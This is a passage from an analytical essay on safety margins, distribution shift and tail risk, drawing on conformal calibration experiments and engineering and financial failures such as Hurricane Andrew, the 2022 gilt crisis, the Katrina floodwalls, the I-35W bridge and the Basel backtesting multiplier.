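Suppose for a moment that nothing is changing, so that past and future episodes are exchangeable. Records are often too short even then. After K past episodes, the next has a 1 in K + 1 chance of being worse than all of them, and a rule based only on ranks, such as conformal calibration, can't tell how much worse. To keep the chance of failure down to δ without assuming anything about the shape of the tail, a developer needs

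K ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

| Accepted chance of failure | Past episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.5%, the insurers' level | 199 |
| 1.3 in a million (β = 4.7) | about 770,000 |

With 36 separate years of share prices, an insurance supervisor can support a yearly failure probability as low as 1 in 37, but no lower. A lower figure depends on a model of the tail, which the data can't confirm for events that rare.

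A longer record helps only if the old episodes resemble the new ones, and a run of 199 yearly loads ending today would start in the 1820s. Developers can sometimes collect episodes from many places at once instead of going further back. But places affected by the same storm or market crash aren't independent, so 100 cities observed for two years may count as far fewer than 200 episodes.

### What a moderate shift does to each margin

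Exchangeability fails in the yearly load example if, as before, the load's mean rises from 100 to 110 and its standard deviation from 20 to 25 while the capacity stays the same.

| Capacity | Yearly chance of failure before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151.5 (insurers' level) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 21 | about 10 times |
| 194 (β = 4.7) | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 2,600 | about 300 times |

The same shift increases the smaller probability by a much larger factor, because a normal tail thins out faster the further it is from the mean. The structural margin's stated probability was therefore much less accurate. Yet a system built to 194 is still over 100 times less likely to fail than one built to 151.5, so a large margin can keep protecting people long after its stated probability has become wrong.

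This shift would emerge slowly in new data. The mean of ten years of loads under the new conditions has a standard error of about 8, so a rise of 10 would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Restoring the original probabilities would require a capacity of 174.4 for the insurers' level and 227.5 for the structural level.

### Guo's experiments

Guo tested how well radii learned from past cases hold up, first in familiar conditions and then in changed ones. The target throughout was a set that contains the true distribution 95% of the time. The main rules were:

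- a bootstrap radius around the raw data
- a radius that a model predicts from features of the problem, around a forecast distribution
- the same prediction, corrected by conformal calibration
- a single fixed radius around the forecast.

The first test used the newsvendor problem, with 25,000 simulated tasks, five kinds of demand and 20 to 500 observations per task. The second used 4,000 simulated portfolios of five assets.

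| Radius rule | Newsvendor: contained | Mean radius | Portfolio: contained | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Predicted | 95.6% | 10.0 | 80.9% | 0.13 |
| Predicted and calibrated | 95.5% | 10.0 | 95.3% | 0.14 |
| Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 100% | 1.12 |

When the new tasks resembled the old ones, calibration met its guarantee. In the portfolio test, it corrected a serious shortfall with only a slightly larger radius, and in the newsvendor test there was no shortfall to correct. The guarantee applies on average, though, and in the newsvendor test the calibrated rate ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand type and sample size.

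Better coverage did little to improve decisions. Guo measured regret, which is how far a decision's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible. In the newsvendor test, all three forecast-based rules had the same regret, 1.22, because the radius doesn't change the order there. The bootstrap rule covered the true distribution less often but had a lower regret, 0.68, because its orders came from the raw data. In the portfolio test, regret was about 0.0033 for every rule. The certificates held in every portfolio task, even for the bootstrap sets, which never contained the true distribution by the measure used.

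#### Unfamiliar conditions

The third test introduced shifts. A neural network forecast the distribution from current conditions, while a simpler rule ignored those conditions and relied on the raw data. Both had calibrated radii, and another version of the neural network's radius included an extra safety margin. Guo ran 1,000 tasks in each of four situations: conditions within, below and above the range of the training data, and a case in which the forecasting model was deliberately wrong.

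| Rule | Familiar | Below range | Above range | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, calibrated | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% |
| Neural network, calibrated | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Neural network with added margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% |

The calibrated neural network scored 94.7% on familiar cases but only 19.4% when conditions changed. A developer who had checked only familiar cases would have had no reason to expect the drop. The added margin fixed the problem outside the training range but gave more protection than necessary in familiar conditions. With the wrong model, however, it recovered only about 14 percentage points of a 76-point shortfall.

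This is probably because the past errors came from a forecast that was roughly right. Extra width can cover somewhat larger errors of the same kind, but the old errors don't show how wrong the forecast will be once its assumptions fail. In this test, ignoring current conditions was safer and led to slightly better decisions, with an average regret of 0.00216 against 0.00237 for the neural network. Adding the margin barely changed the network's regret.

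#### An abrupt change

Some rules update the radius as outcomes arrive. Guo simulated a single history of 1,500 steps with both sudden and gradual changes. A fixed conformal radius contained the new distribution at 890 steps (59%) and never recovered after the sudden change. An adaptive controller, which adjusts the radius in response to its misses, reached 94.9% overall and recovered after 123 steps. A rule that gives recent errors more weight reached 94.7% and recovered after 292 steps.

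These are good results for adaptive rules, but the developer learns about the change only once it is under way. Over 123 steps, protection is doubtful for about four months if each step is a day, and for 123 years if each step is a hurricane season, which is longer than modern insurance modelling has existed. A long-run average near 95% also doesn't show whether the misses are spread evenly or bunched just after the change, when they would probably do the most harm.

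#### Real markets

For the last test, Guo rebalanced portfolios every month from December 2007 to December 2025, using one set of 49 American industries and another of ten exchange-traded funds. Each month, 12 past periods were available for calibration. With 12 errors, the rule for 95% confidence sets the radius at the 13th smallest, which does not exist, so the correct radius was infinite and the five conformal variants could not be used. Twelve periods could support at most 92.3% confidence.

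A radius with an added safety margin, which carries no such guarantee, performed well by comparison. It covered the following month's returns 94.0% of the time for the industries and 95.4% for the funds, while the same radius without the margin covered them 77.3% and 80.6% of the time. The industry portfolio returned 10.38% a year with the margin and 10.39% without it. During the COVID crash, the protected portfolio lost money at an annualized rate of 62%. It had to stay fully invested, so a cautious radius could only push it towards equal shares in assets that were all falling.

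All the multivariate figures are approximate. In the simulated portfolios and the tests of unfamiliar conditions, Guo replaced the exact Wasserstein distance with a faster estimate based on 64 points. In a small check against exact calculations, the estimate was off by about 25% on average, and many of the underlying calculations had not fully converged. The true distribution of the market data is unknown, so Guo used the next month's returns in its place. Differences of a few percentage points between rules may therefore mean little. The fall from 94.7% to 19.4% is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of estimate was used both to set the radii and to score them.

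### Hurricane Andrew

On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew came ashore just south of Miami. It cost insurers $15.5 billion. The most expensive hurricane until then, Hugo in 1989, had cost them $4.2 billion. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) reports that nine insurers failed as a direct result of Andrew, leaving more than $400 million in unpaid claims, and that a tenth failed because the surviving insurers had to contribute towards those claims. Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022) gives the number of failures as eleven, and Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) gives it as twelve. Fortune adds that the country's largest home insurer, State Farm Fire & Casualty, survived only because its parent company put in emergency capital.

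The industry had not expected a loss on this scale. Even after Hugo, it estimated that a hurricane anywhere along the coast would probably cost at most $7 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Insurers estimated possible catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected and did not track the property they covered. A former catastrophe modeller recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that reinsurers relied on market share and past losses.

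Past losses were a poor guide for two reasons. The 1970s and 1980s had been quiet, after a much stormier period from the late 1940s to the late 1960s. Meanwhile, people kept moving to the coast. The value of insured coastal property in Florida rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, so a storm that cost $1 billion in 1980 might have cost $2.6 billion in 1993. Lecomte and Gahagan report that six of the nine failed insurers dated only from the mid-1980s. The claims records of those six covered little except the quiet period.

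Better information was available. Lecomte and Gahagan list 24 major hurricanes that struck Florida between 1900 and 1997, or about one every four years. If storms arrive at random at that rate, any given seven years has nearly a one in five chance of passing without a major hurricane, so the seven-year gap before Andrew was weak evidence that the danger had fallen.

Karen Clark, whose company sold computer models of catastrophes, wrote three months after the storm that the damage "should have come as no surprise". Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, points out that Andrew's winds were about as strong as Hugo's, but the Miami area had nearly four times the population of Charleston, the city closest to Hugo's path. Multiplying Hugo's cost by four gives about $17 billion, which is close to Andrew's $15.5 billion. The match is partly luck, because Hugo's total includes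 damage in the Caribbean and its strongest winds missed Charleston. Even so, an insurer could have done this calculation in 1990 and seen that $7 billion was too low.

Within hours of landfall, Clark's firm made a more careful estimate of up to $13 billion. The industry was sceptical, according to the firm, which was later named AIR Worldwide. Clark and AIR had models to sell, and losses are much easier to estimate once the storm's path is known than years ahead. The estimate was still too low. Investigators later found problems that a wind map could not have shown: builders had ignored building codes, some designs were faulty, and shortages of labour and materials had raised the cost of repairs.

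Insurers could have seen much of the danger from Hurricane Andrew in existing, separate records of storms and property, without having to foresee a new kind of hurricane. Instead, they relied on their past losses, which combined the weather, the buildings and the number of policies in one figure. That figure was out of date because the buildings and policies had changed.

### Interest rates below zero

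The Solvency II interest-rate stress went wrong because of how regulators used past data. Life insurers owe payments decades ahead, and when interest rates fall, the value of those payments usually rises by more than the value of the insurers' assets. Bauer and Huggenberger explain that regulators measured past yearly changes as a *proportion* of the starting rate, then set the stress to match the most extreme half per cent of those changes.

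A proportional stress gets smaller in percentage points as rates fall. The table compares an illustrative stress that cuts every rate by 30% with a "shifted" stress that adds 4 percentage points to the rate, cuts the result by 15%, and then subtracts the 4 points. The two stresses give the same result when the rate is 4%.

| Rate before the stress | After a proportional stress | After a shifted stress |
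|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 0% | 0% | −0.6% |
| −0.5% | −0.35% | −1.03% |

The proportional stress has no effect on a rate of zero, and this simple version *raises* a negative rate. European rates did fall below zero. In February 2018, the *Letter to EC on final advice Solvency II* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, acknowledged that the existing approach "does not cater for negative interest rates" and called this an unintended technical inconsistency. In the accompanying advice, EIOPA (2018) described the risk as "severely underestimated". Companies with their own models had already adapted them to negative rates.

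Past data could not settle what should replace the old stress. Many respondents to EIOPA's consultation objected that large changes seen when rates were higher could not simply be applied when rates were low. Others complained that the data covered too few years. A few defended the proportional stress because it requires less capital when rates are low, which they said keeps the rules from making a downturn worse.

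EIOPA had proposed two replacements, which most respondents rejected, and then adopted a version of the shifted approach that the industry preferred. In one of the respondents' tests, actual rate changes exceeded the shifted stress on 21 days, exactly the half per cent that the rules allow, and never exceeded either of EIOPA's first proposals. The respondents concluded that those proposals were too cautious. But if 21 days is half a per cent, the test used about 4,200 daily readings of yearly changes. Consecutive readings overlap almost completely, so they cover only about 17 separate years, too few to distinguish a 1-in-200 stress from a much milder or harsher one.

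Option prices contained information about the size of the risk that was not in the historical record. Bauer and Huggenberger used the prices of options on future interest rates to estimate a 1-in-200 fall in the ten-year rate for every month from 2006 to 2019. Their estimates averaged 1.39 percentage points and were always larger than the official stress, on average almost twice as large. A revised stress that EIOPA proposed in 2020 averaged 1.50 points over the same period. Such estimates depend on the adjustment for investors' dislike of risk, but regulators could have seen from them that the stress was too mild years before EIOPA's advice.

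The missing provision for negative rates had a simpler cause. A record of positive rates can't show how far rates might fall below zero, but regulators didn't need data to see that 30% of zero is zero, and they could have found the gap by trying the formula on a few rates that had not yet occurred.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

In Britain the historical record was accurate, but the next event was far larger than anything in it. Many British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy long-term government bonds (gilts) so that their assets rise and fall with the cost of future pensions. When gilt yields rise, gilt prices fall and lenders ask for more collateral. Suppose a fund holds £300 million of gilts with £100 million of its own money, and each percentage-point rise in yields cuts the value of the gilts by 20%. A one-point rise would cost the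 fund £60 million.

The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) reports that in late September 2022, yields on 30-year gilts rose faster than at any other time in data going back to 2000. They twice rose by more than 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in a day, when the previous record was 29. Their rise over four days was more than twice the largest earlier one, during the market panic of March 2020, and more than three times any other.

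The worst single days were perhaps a fifth beyond the old record, but the four-day move was more than double it. The new feature was mainly that several very bad days came in a row. An analyst who had estimated the four-day risk from daily moves, treating each day as independent, would have missed this even with a reasonable estimate for one day.

Forced selling helps explain why bad days followed one another. Funds that could not raise collateral quickly enough had to sell gilts into a market with few buyers, which threatened to push prices down further and trigger more demands for collateral. Pooled funds, which each serve many small pension schemes, were especially slow to collect money. The Bank of England bought long-dated gilts from 28 September to 14 October to stop the spiral.

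No rule based only on past yields could have allowed for a move this large without a bold assumption about the tail. But the spiral depended on current facts: how much the funds had borrowed, what their lenders could demand, and how many days the schemes needed to send cash. Anyone who had collected those facts could have estimated how many gilts the funds would have to sell after a given rise in yields. That estimate would not have predicted the first shock, but it might have shown that a moderate shock could grow into an extreme one.

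Afterwards, regulators had to choose a new margin. Funds had built up enough resources to survive a rise of 300 to 400 basis points, and in March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended a permanent minimum of around 250. Bank of England staff explained the figure as the sum of two parts:

- About 170 basis points for a crisis across the whole market. They described this as a 1-in-100-year move over five days in the yields of 30-year gilts linked to inflation, and as similar in scale to September 2022.
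- About 80 basis points so that a fund could keep operating while it raised new money. This is the 99.8th percentile of five-day moves over the previous ten years.

Funds may draw on this margin in a crisis, but in normal times they need to hold more than the minimum so that everyday movements don't take them below it. The five days are based on how quickly the committee expects pension schemes to deliver collateral. A fund whose schemes take longer has to withstand a larger move, so better administration can reduce the capital a fund needs.

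The 250 figure allows for forced sales, which improves on a margin based on ordinary volatility, but its probabilities are less reliable. If episodes are exchangeable, estimating a 1-in-100-year level requires 99 years of data, and the staff's comparisons start in 2000. Ten years contain about 2,500 overlapping five-day moves, so only about five exceed the 99.8th percentile, and all five could come from one crisis.

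Both parts also depend heavily on the crisis having already happened. In August 2022, the largest four-day move on record was less than half the size of the one that followed. A regulator who had used the same method then, adding an allowance for ordinary volatility to the worst move so far, would probably have set a total close to or below the 170 basis points that the first part alone now covers.

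## Was the margin too small, or did it guard against the wrong hazard?

Before the gilt crisis of 2022, pension funds had prepared for the right hazard but underestimated its size. Other systems fail because of a hazard that nobody included in the calculation. A larger margin helps against loads just beyond what the old margin covered, but it may do nothing about an omitted hazard.

Suppose a hidden fault in a joint gives the system in the yearly load example an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, whatever the load. At a capacity of 151.5, the total chance of failure is about 1 in 167 a year, and overloads cause five in six failures. Raising the capacity to 194 nearly eliminates overloads and brings the total down to about 1 in 1,000. Until someone finds the fault, adding more capacity will barely reduce the total further.

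In a field with large margins, most failures in accident reports will come from neglected hazards, because the margins have already prevented most other failures. Such reports therefore don't show that the margins were useless.

### Ronan Point, 1968

On 16 May 1968, leaking gas exploded in an 18th-floor flat at Ronan Point, a London tower block built from large prefabricated concrete panels. The explosion blew out part of a load-bearing wall, and the whole south-east corner of the block collapsed, above and below the flat. Four people died.

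The housing minister told Parliament that a public inquiry had blamed the design, not the workmanship (Hansard, 1968). The local council had certified that the block met the by-laws. According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the inquiry concluded that most engineers working on tall blocks of this kind had not considered progressive collapse, in which one failure brings down the parts that depend on it.

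The joints had a wide margin against wind. The Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings* (1985) gives a design wind speed of 38 metres per second, which corresponds to a pressure of about 0.13 pounds per square inch (psi). In a full-size test after the collapse, the critical joint failed at 1.8 psi, roughly 14 times the wind pressure, according to a comment piece in Inside Housing. But gas explosions in buildings can reach about 3 psi, and occasionally more. Doubling the safety factor on wind would probably have left the joint unchanged, because it was already strong enough to meet the higher requirement, and a designer would have had a reason to strengthen it only after considering explosions.

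The inquiry also raised concerns about high winds. In a December answer recorded in Hansard (1968), the government suggested that new studies might show the risk of collapse from wind to be small compared with that from explosions.

In 1970, new building regulations required protection against progressive collapse in buildings of five or more storeys, based on a pressure of 5 psi. The government's earlier advice on tall panel blocks was either to arrange the structure so that other parts could carry the load when one failed, or to make the critical parts strong enough to survive. The Building Research Establishment describes 5 psi as a practical target chosen "in the absence of unequivocal objective data". Blocks without gas had to withstand only half that pressure, a compromise based on the pressure at which a typical ceiling slab in Ronan Point would fail.

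### Steel frames at Northridge, 1994

Before the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, engineers expected the beams in welded steel frames to absorb shaking by bending permanently without breaking. During the earthquake, connections between beams and columns fractured, with little sign that the steel had yielded first. More than 150 buildings had damage, but none of these frames collapsed.

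Their designers had followed the rules, and long use had not revealed the problem. SAC Joint Venture's *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* notes that engineers had routinely specified the connection since 1970 and that the Uniform Building Code prescribed it for earthquake design from 1985 to 1994.

A larger factor on the earthquake load would have produced heavier beams, but a heavier beam can put more force on its welds before it bends, so the welds might still have broken first. These frames depended on the beams bending before the connections broke, and a factor on the load doesn't control that order. After the earthquake, engineers stopped accepting the old connection for seismic use and worked on new connection designs, tighter material specifications and better control of welding.

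### The New Orleans floodwalls, 2005

When Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on 29 August 2005, four floodwalls gave way before water reached their tops. The wall at the 17th Street Canal failed when the water was about five feet below its top and well below the design level. The Hurricane Katrina External Review Panel (2007), in *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System*, explains that the designers had aimed for a safety factor of 1.3, meaning that the strength of the soil resisting a slide would be 1.3 times the force causing one. The panel places 1.3 at the low end of accepted engineering values, and the minimum in US Army Corps of Engineers guidance is 1.4 to 1.5.

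The designers also overestimated the strength of the clay, partly because they combined samples from about a mile and a half of levee. The samples came from under the centre of the levee, whose weight had compacted the clay there. The designers used a strength of 0.19 tons per square foot, but the average near the breach was about 0.13. They also failed to consider that the wall might lean and let water into a gap behind it. The gap left less soil to resist a slide and added water pressure, which together lowered the safety factor by about 30%.

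The wall fails when the safety factor falls below 1. Because the factor is proportional to soil strength, a rough calculation can show how large a target factor would have covered these errors.

| Target factor | With weaker soil | With the gap | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 2.1 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.01 |

A target of 1.5 would just have covered either error alone, but covering both would have required about 2.1. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because in the panel's analysis the factor fell from 1.21 to 1.0 as the water rose. If a target of 1.5 had raised the whole calculation in proportion, the factor would have been about 1.15 at the water level where it fell to 1.0. The wall might then have held, at least until the water rose further.

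A larger safety factor against sliding would have helped less at the London Avenue Canal, where the levee stood on marsh soil over sand. At the southern breach, water seeped through the sand, lifted and cracked the marsh layer on the city side, then washed out the sand beneath the wall. The designers had considered seepage, but they left the marsh layer out of their flow diagrams. The panel concludes that a more rigorous analysis would have predicted the problem, which deeper steel sheets or relief wells could have controlled.

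The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Summary of Engineering Lessons* (2006) puts more blame on the size of the margins. It lists small safety factors as a cause of the failures, alongside cost cutting and errors in design, construction and maintenance. It also found that the steel sheets at five of the most important sites were too short to stop seepage. Repair crews replaced sheets less than 30 feet long with ones often 60 feet or longer.

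Investigators disagreed about which hazard caused two of the largest breaches on the Industrial Canal. An official investigation attributed one to water pouring over the wall and the other to weak clay. The Independent Levee Investigation Team attributed both to seepage under the wall. The Corps later added concrete pads behind the wall to prevent erosion by overflowing water. If the independent team is right, the pads don't protect the wall from the seepage that caused the breaches.

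### The I-35W bridge, 2007

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and collapsed during the evening rush on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people. *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), by the US transport accident investigator (NTSB), traces the collapse to gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that join a bridge's beams. The plates that failed were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch.

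The design rules were meant to keep the stress in the plates below 55% of the level at which the steel deforms permanently, which is a safety factor of about 1.8. The plates had roughly half the required resistance, so the error used up the whole margin. According to the NTSB's computer models, parts of the plates were already deforming under the bridge's own weight when it opened. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 added weight, and on the day of the collapse a construction crew had placed equipment and materials above a weak section.

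NTSB concluded that the design firm never made all the necessary calculations for the Minneapolis bridge's gusset plates, although it knew how. Surviving sheets from the preliminary design include the forces between the main horizontal members but not those from the diagonals. The plates were already conservative for the forces that were included, so a larger safety factor might not have made them any thicker. Applying the existing factor to all the forces would have been enough. In HeraldNet's *Gusset plates faulted in Minneapolis freeway bridge collapse*, NTSB's highway safety director says "this bridge would still be there" if the plates had been properly sized.

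In January 2008, the NTSB recommended that owners of similar bridges check every structural element, including gusset plates, before making changes that might significantly increase the stress. Federal highway officials issued matching advice the same day.

### Human error

The engineers at New Orleans and Minneapolis made mistakes that colleagues could have caught using the knowledge of the time. The engineers at Ronan Point and Northridge followed accepted practice that was wrong, so checking their designs more carefully against the code would not have prevented those failures.

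Calgaro and Gulvanessian write in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that actual failure rates depend mainly on human errors, and that the calculated probabilities are only notional. Both worked on the Eurocodes' basic standard, but they give no count of failures to support the claim. We can't get a representative count from four famous disasters either, because investigators and journalists pay most attention to unusual cases.

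If the claim is right, reducing errors prevents more collapses than adding strength. In the earlier example, where mistakes caused 10 of the 11.3 collapses per million each year, eliminating every overload failure would reduce the total only to 10. Better checking that caught half the mistakes would reduce it to 6.3.

Calgaro and Gulvanessian describe how the Eurocodes provide for both larger margins and checks on the work. For buildings where a failure would do more harm, the basic standard suggests raising the load factors by 10%, and it sets out levels of design supervision and of inspection during construction. They attribute the higher reliability of bridges compared with buildings to stricter supervision, materials control and inspection, though their graph of this difference is only schematic.

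### Insurers

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about 2.2 times the maximum they had expected from a single hurricane. If an insurer's own losses exceeded its expected maximum by the same factor, 2.2 times the capital would have covered them.

However, the value of insured coastal property in Florida had been growing by almost 8% a year. At that rate it multiplies by 2.2 in less than 11 years, so an insurer that set its capital once and then stopped tracking the property it insured would have used up the extra margin in that time. More capital would have helped in 1992, but managers still needed to track the insured property to know when to raise more capital or write fewer policies.

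A larger margin would not have fixed the interest-rate stress in Solvency II, because cutting a rate of zero by any percentage leaves it at zero.

### How a robust model can guard against the wrong shift

In learned systems, a larger radius can even make a decision worse. Suppose a developer trains a program to predict the depth of water on a road from recent rainfall. In the training data, the depth in inches always equals the rainfall, which averages 2 inches. The program predicts θ × rainfall, and its loss is the size of the error, so it learns θ = 1. Then the drains clog and the depth becomes twice the rainfall, though no more rain falls than before. The best θ is now 2.

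Some robust methods, including the logistic regression recipe described earlier, protect against changes in the inputs but assume that outcomes stay the same. Here, such a method would minimize

2 × |1 − θ| + ε × |θ|

The first term is the average error on the training data. The second is the most that this error can increase when the rainfall figures change by an average of ε inches, if rainfall has no upper limit. When ε is below 2, the program keeps θ = 1, and its average error after the drains clog is 2 inches. When ε is above 2, it chooses θ = 0 and predicts a dry road however hard it rains, so its average error after the clog is 4 inches.

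The larger radius doubles the error because it protects against unreliable rainfall figures by making the program rely on them less. Once the drains clog, the program needs to respond to rainfall more strongly.

The developer could let the worst case change the depths as well. If an inch of depth counts the same as an inch of rain, the clogged drains produce a distribution at distance 2, so a radius of 2 covers it. The problem becomes

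minimize over θ: 2 × |1 − θ| + ε × max(|θ|, 1)

The best choice is now θ = 1 at every radius. With a radius of 2, the certificate is 2 inches, which equals the average error after the drains clog. The developer gets an accurate warning but no better predictions.

The Wasserstein distance is the same for this shift as for a harmless one. If a wet year adds an inch of rain and an inch of water on the road each time, the distribution is also at distance 2, but θ = 1 still predicts every depth correctly. Li and colleagues prove that the excess loss of an ordinary, non-robust model grows at most in proportion to the distance, apart from terms such as sampling error, and they give an example showing that this dependence can't be improved in general. Their bound applies to both shifts, but only the clogged drains cause errors.

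The study of 7,650 tabular shifts attributed changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes to missing variables, and the state of the drains is that kind of variable. If the developer recorded it, the program could learn when to use θ = 1 and when to use θ = 2. A few depth measurements after the change would also reveal the new relation. Either would help more than a larger radius around the old data.

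### What a general margin can absorb

Defenders of large margins can reply that nobody can list every hazard, and that spare strength often helps against the ones designers miss. The I-35W bridge is good evidence for this, because it carried traffic for 40 years even though its plates had half the required resistance. In the models, the steel that deformed at lower loads was surrounded by steel that still held it in place, which may explain why the bridge stood so long. With a safety factor much smaller than 1.8, the same mistake might have brought it down far sooner.

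The NTSB also describes a smaller error that the margin could absorb. Some steel samples from the bridge's main members tested below the specified minimum strength. Federal engineers considered this normal variation, which conservative design rules allow for.

After its repair, Ronan Point stood for another 16 years with gaps in the mortar and concrete of many joints. The Building Research Establishment found no signs of distress, but it judged the margin at the most heavily loaded joints unacceptable. It calculated that the stress there was over 13 newtons per square millimetre, while well-made joints had failed in tests at about 25. If only half the width of the mortar was sound, the stress in the mortar would double. The strongest wind recorded since the repair had produced only about 74% of the design wind effect, so the building's survival was encouraging but did not test the full margin.

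For learned systems, Guo's simulations support both sides, because the added margin made up for a moderately wrong forecast but not for a badly wrong one.

A margin on the output has similar limits in the flood example. Suppose the developer adds 2 inches to every predicted depth. After the drains clog, 2 inches of rain leave 4 inches of water, and the program correctly predicts 4. But 5 inches of rain leave 10 inches of water, and the program predicts only 7. The margin is too small in the heaviest storms, which are the most dangerous for passengers.

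A general margin is therefore most useful against unforeseen errors that act in the same direction as the load it was sized for. Weak steel, extra traffic and poor mortar all use up the same spare strength. But an explosion pushes a wall sideways, so extra strength to carry the floors above may not help.

### Redundancy

Redundancy means that other parts can take over when one fails, and designers can check for it without knowing what will cause the failure. The Building Research Establishment describes a test in which engineers remove one structural element on paper and calculate whether the rest would stand. Ronan Point would have failed this test regardless of whether gas, a vehicle or a bomb had destroyed the wall panel. The I-35W bridge had no alternative path for its loads, so the failure of one joint brought down the main span.

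A backup should not share the weakness of the system it backs up. Suppose a floor has two supports, either of which can hold it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, both fail in about one year in a million. But if a fire destroys both once in 10,000 years, the floor falls about 100 times as often. Similarly, two flood detectors trained on the same dry-weather data may miss the same flood.

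The backup also has to be built for the conditions after the first failure. New Orleans had secondary levees behind some of its outer levees, but the outer levees failed so early that they did little to weaken the surge. Water poured over the lower secondary levees along much of their length. Most of the secondary levees were made of clay and suffered little damage, so the Independent Levee Investigation Team recommended raising them.

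Designers can also limit the damage when a load exceeds the margin. Water that flows over a levee for a few hours causes much less flooding than a breach. The team estimated that concrete pads to prevent erosion behind one failed floodwall would have added less than 5% to that section's total cost. The Corps believed it could not install them because Congress had told it to design for a particular water level, and the pads would only matter above that level. The Corps estimated from modelling that nearly two-thirds of the deaths would not have occurred if the levees and floodwalls had held and the pumps had kept working.

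### Limits on use

Operators can avoid a hazard instead of building something to withstand it. In August 1968, the British government advised councils to cut off the gas in blocks that might suffer progressive collapse. Within weeks, this removed the main source of explosions, whereas strengthening the buildings took much longer.

The limit later became hard to enforce. By the 1980s, the concern was that tenants might heat their flats with bottled gas, which the council could not easily prevent. The Building Research Establishment thought that bottled gas might produce slightly higher pressures than piped gas, because it collects near the floor, where furniture makes the burning more turbulent. The Establishment recommended preventing the use of bottled gas for heating or, if that was impossible, strengthening the walls to the full 5 psi standard. One firm of consultants wanted a 10 psi standard.

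A limit also has to cover the loads that occur. HeraldNet reported that NTSB board members criticized Minnesota officials for allowing 287 tons of construction material on the I-35W bridge. The NTSB found that bridge owners lacked guidance on such loads. The equivalent limit for driverless cars restricts where and when they drive. It fails if the operator can't tell in time that conditions have exceeded it, as happened to Waymo in Atlanta.

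### Independent checking

A second engineer can find mistakes that a larger safety factor would only partly cover, but this depends on what the engineer checks. The firm that designed the I-35W bridge had a process for reviewing calculations several times, but no explicit step for making sure that every necessary calculation existed. State and federal officials also examined parts of the design closely enough to object to the type of steel and the pattern of rivets at a typical joint, but they did not notice that the calculations for the main gusset plates were missing.

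A reviewer should list the ways the system could fail before looking at the designer's work. The Independent Levee Investigation Team similarly recommends that engineers treat every failure mechanism as a threat until analysis rules it out or the design deals with it. For a learned system, an outside tester could ask which changes in the world would make the same inputs lead to different outcomes, then test the system under some of those changes. Repeating the developer's validation would miss a hazard that its data don't contain.

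Checks also need repeating when knowledge improves. In 1985, a full-scale test by the Corps bent a floodwall by nearly 3 inches at ground level, and the researchers warned that failure might have been imminent. Computer models in the late 1990s showed that water could enter a gap behind such a wall. Nobody used these findings to recheck the existing walls in New Orleans before Katrina.

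## Should a margin be fixed in advance or adjusted as evidence arrives?

The New Orleans floodwalls kept their original margin even after tests and computer models gave reason to doubt it. A margin fixed in advance can go out of date, especially if nobody has the job of changing it. The argument for fixing it anyway is that people under pressure will find reasons to lower any margin they can change. An adjustable margin lets a company learn from experience, but the company can also persuade itself or its regulator to accept a smaller one. The margin may also rise straight after a disaster, when the company can least afford it.

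In 1996, bank regulators tried a compromise. They let the margin change, but fixed the rule for changing it in advance.

### The Basel multiplier

The Basel Committee (then spelled Basle), which sets international standards for bank supervision, wrote the rule to cover losses on banks' trading. Each bank uses its own model to estimate the loss that its positions should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, which is a 99% value-at-risk. Under the rule, as the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets it out, the bank must hold

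capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and m × (average VaR over the past 60 business days)

The multiplier m is at least 3, so a bank whose VaR stays at $100 million has to hold $300 million.

A yearly record of the model's errors can raise m. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) compares the trading result on each of the latest 250 trading days with a one-day VaR, also at 99%. A loss larger than the VaR is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period. The capital rule uses ten-day losses, but Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, explain that the test uses single days because a year contains only about 26 separate ten-day periods, too few to tell a good model from a bad one.

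| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The increases are meant to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If daily results are normal, the 99% point is about 13% further from the mean than the 98% point, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 increases it by the same proportion. The committee also allowed for fat tails when it chose the increases.

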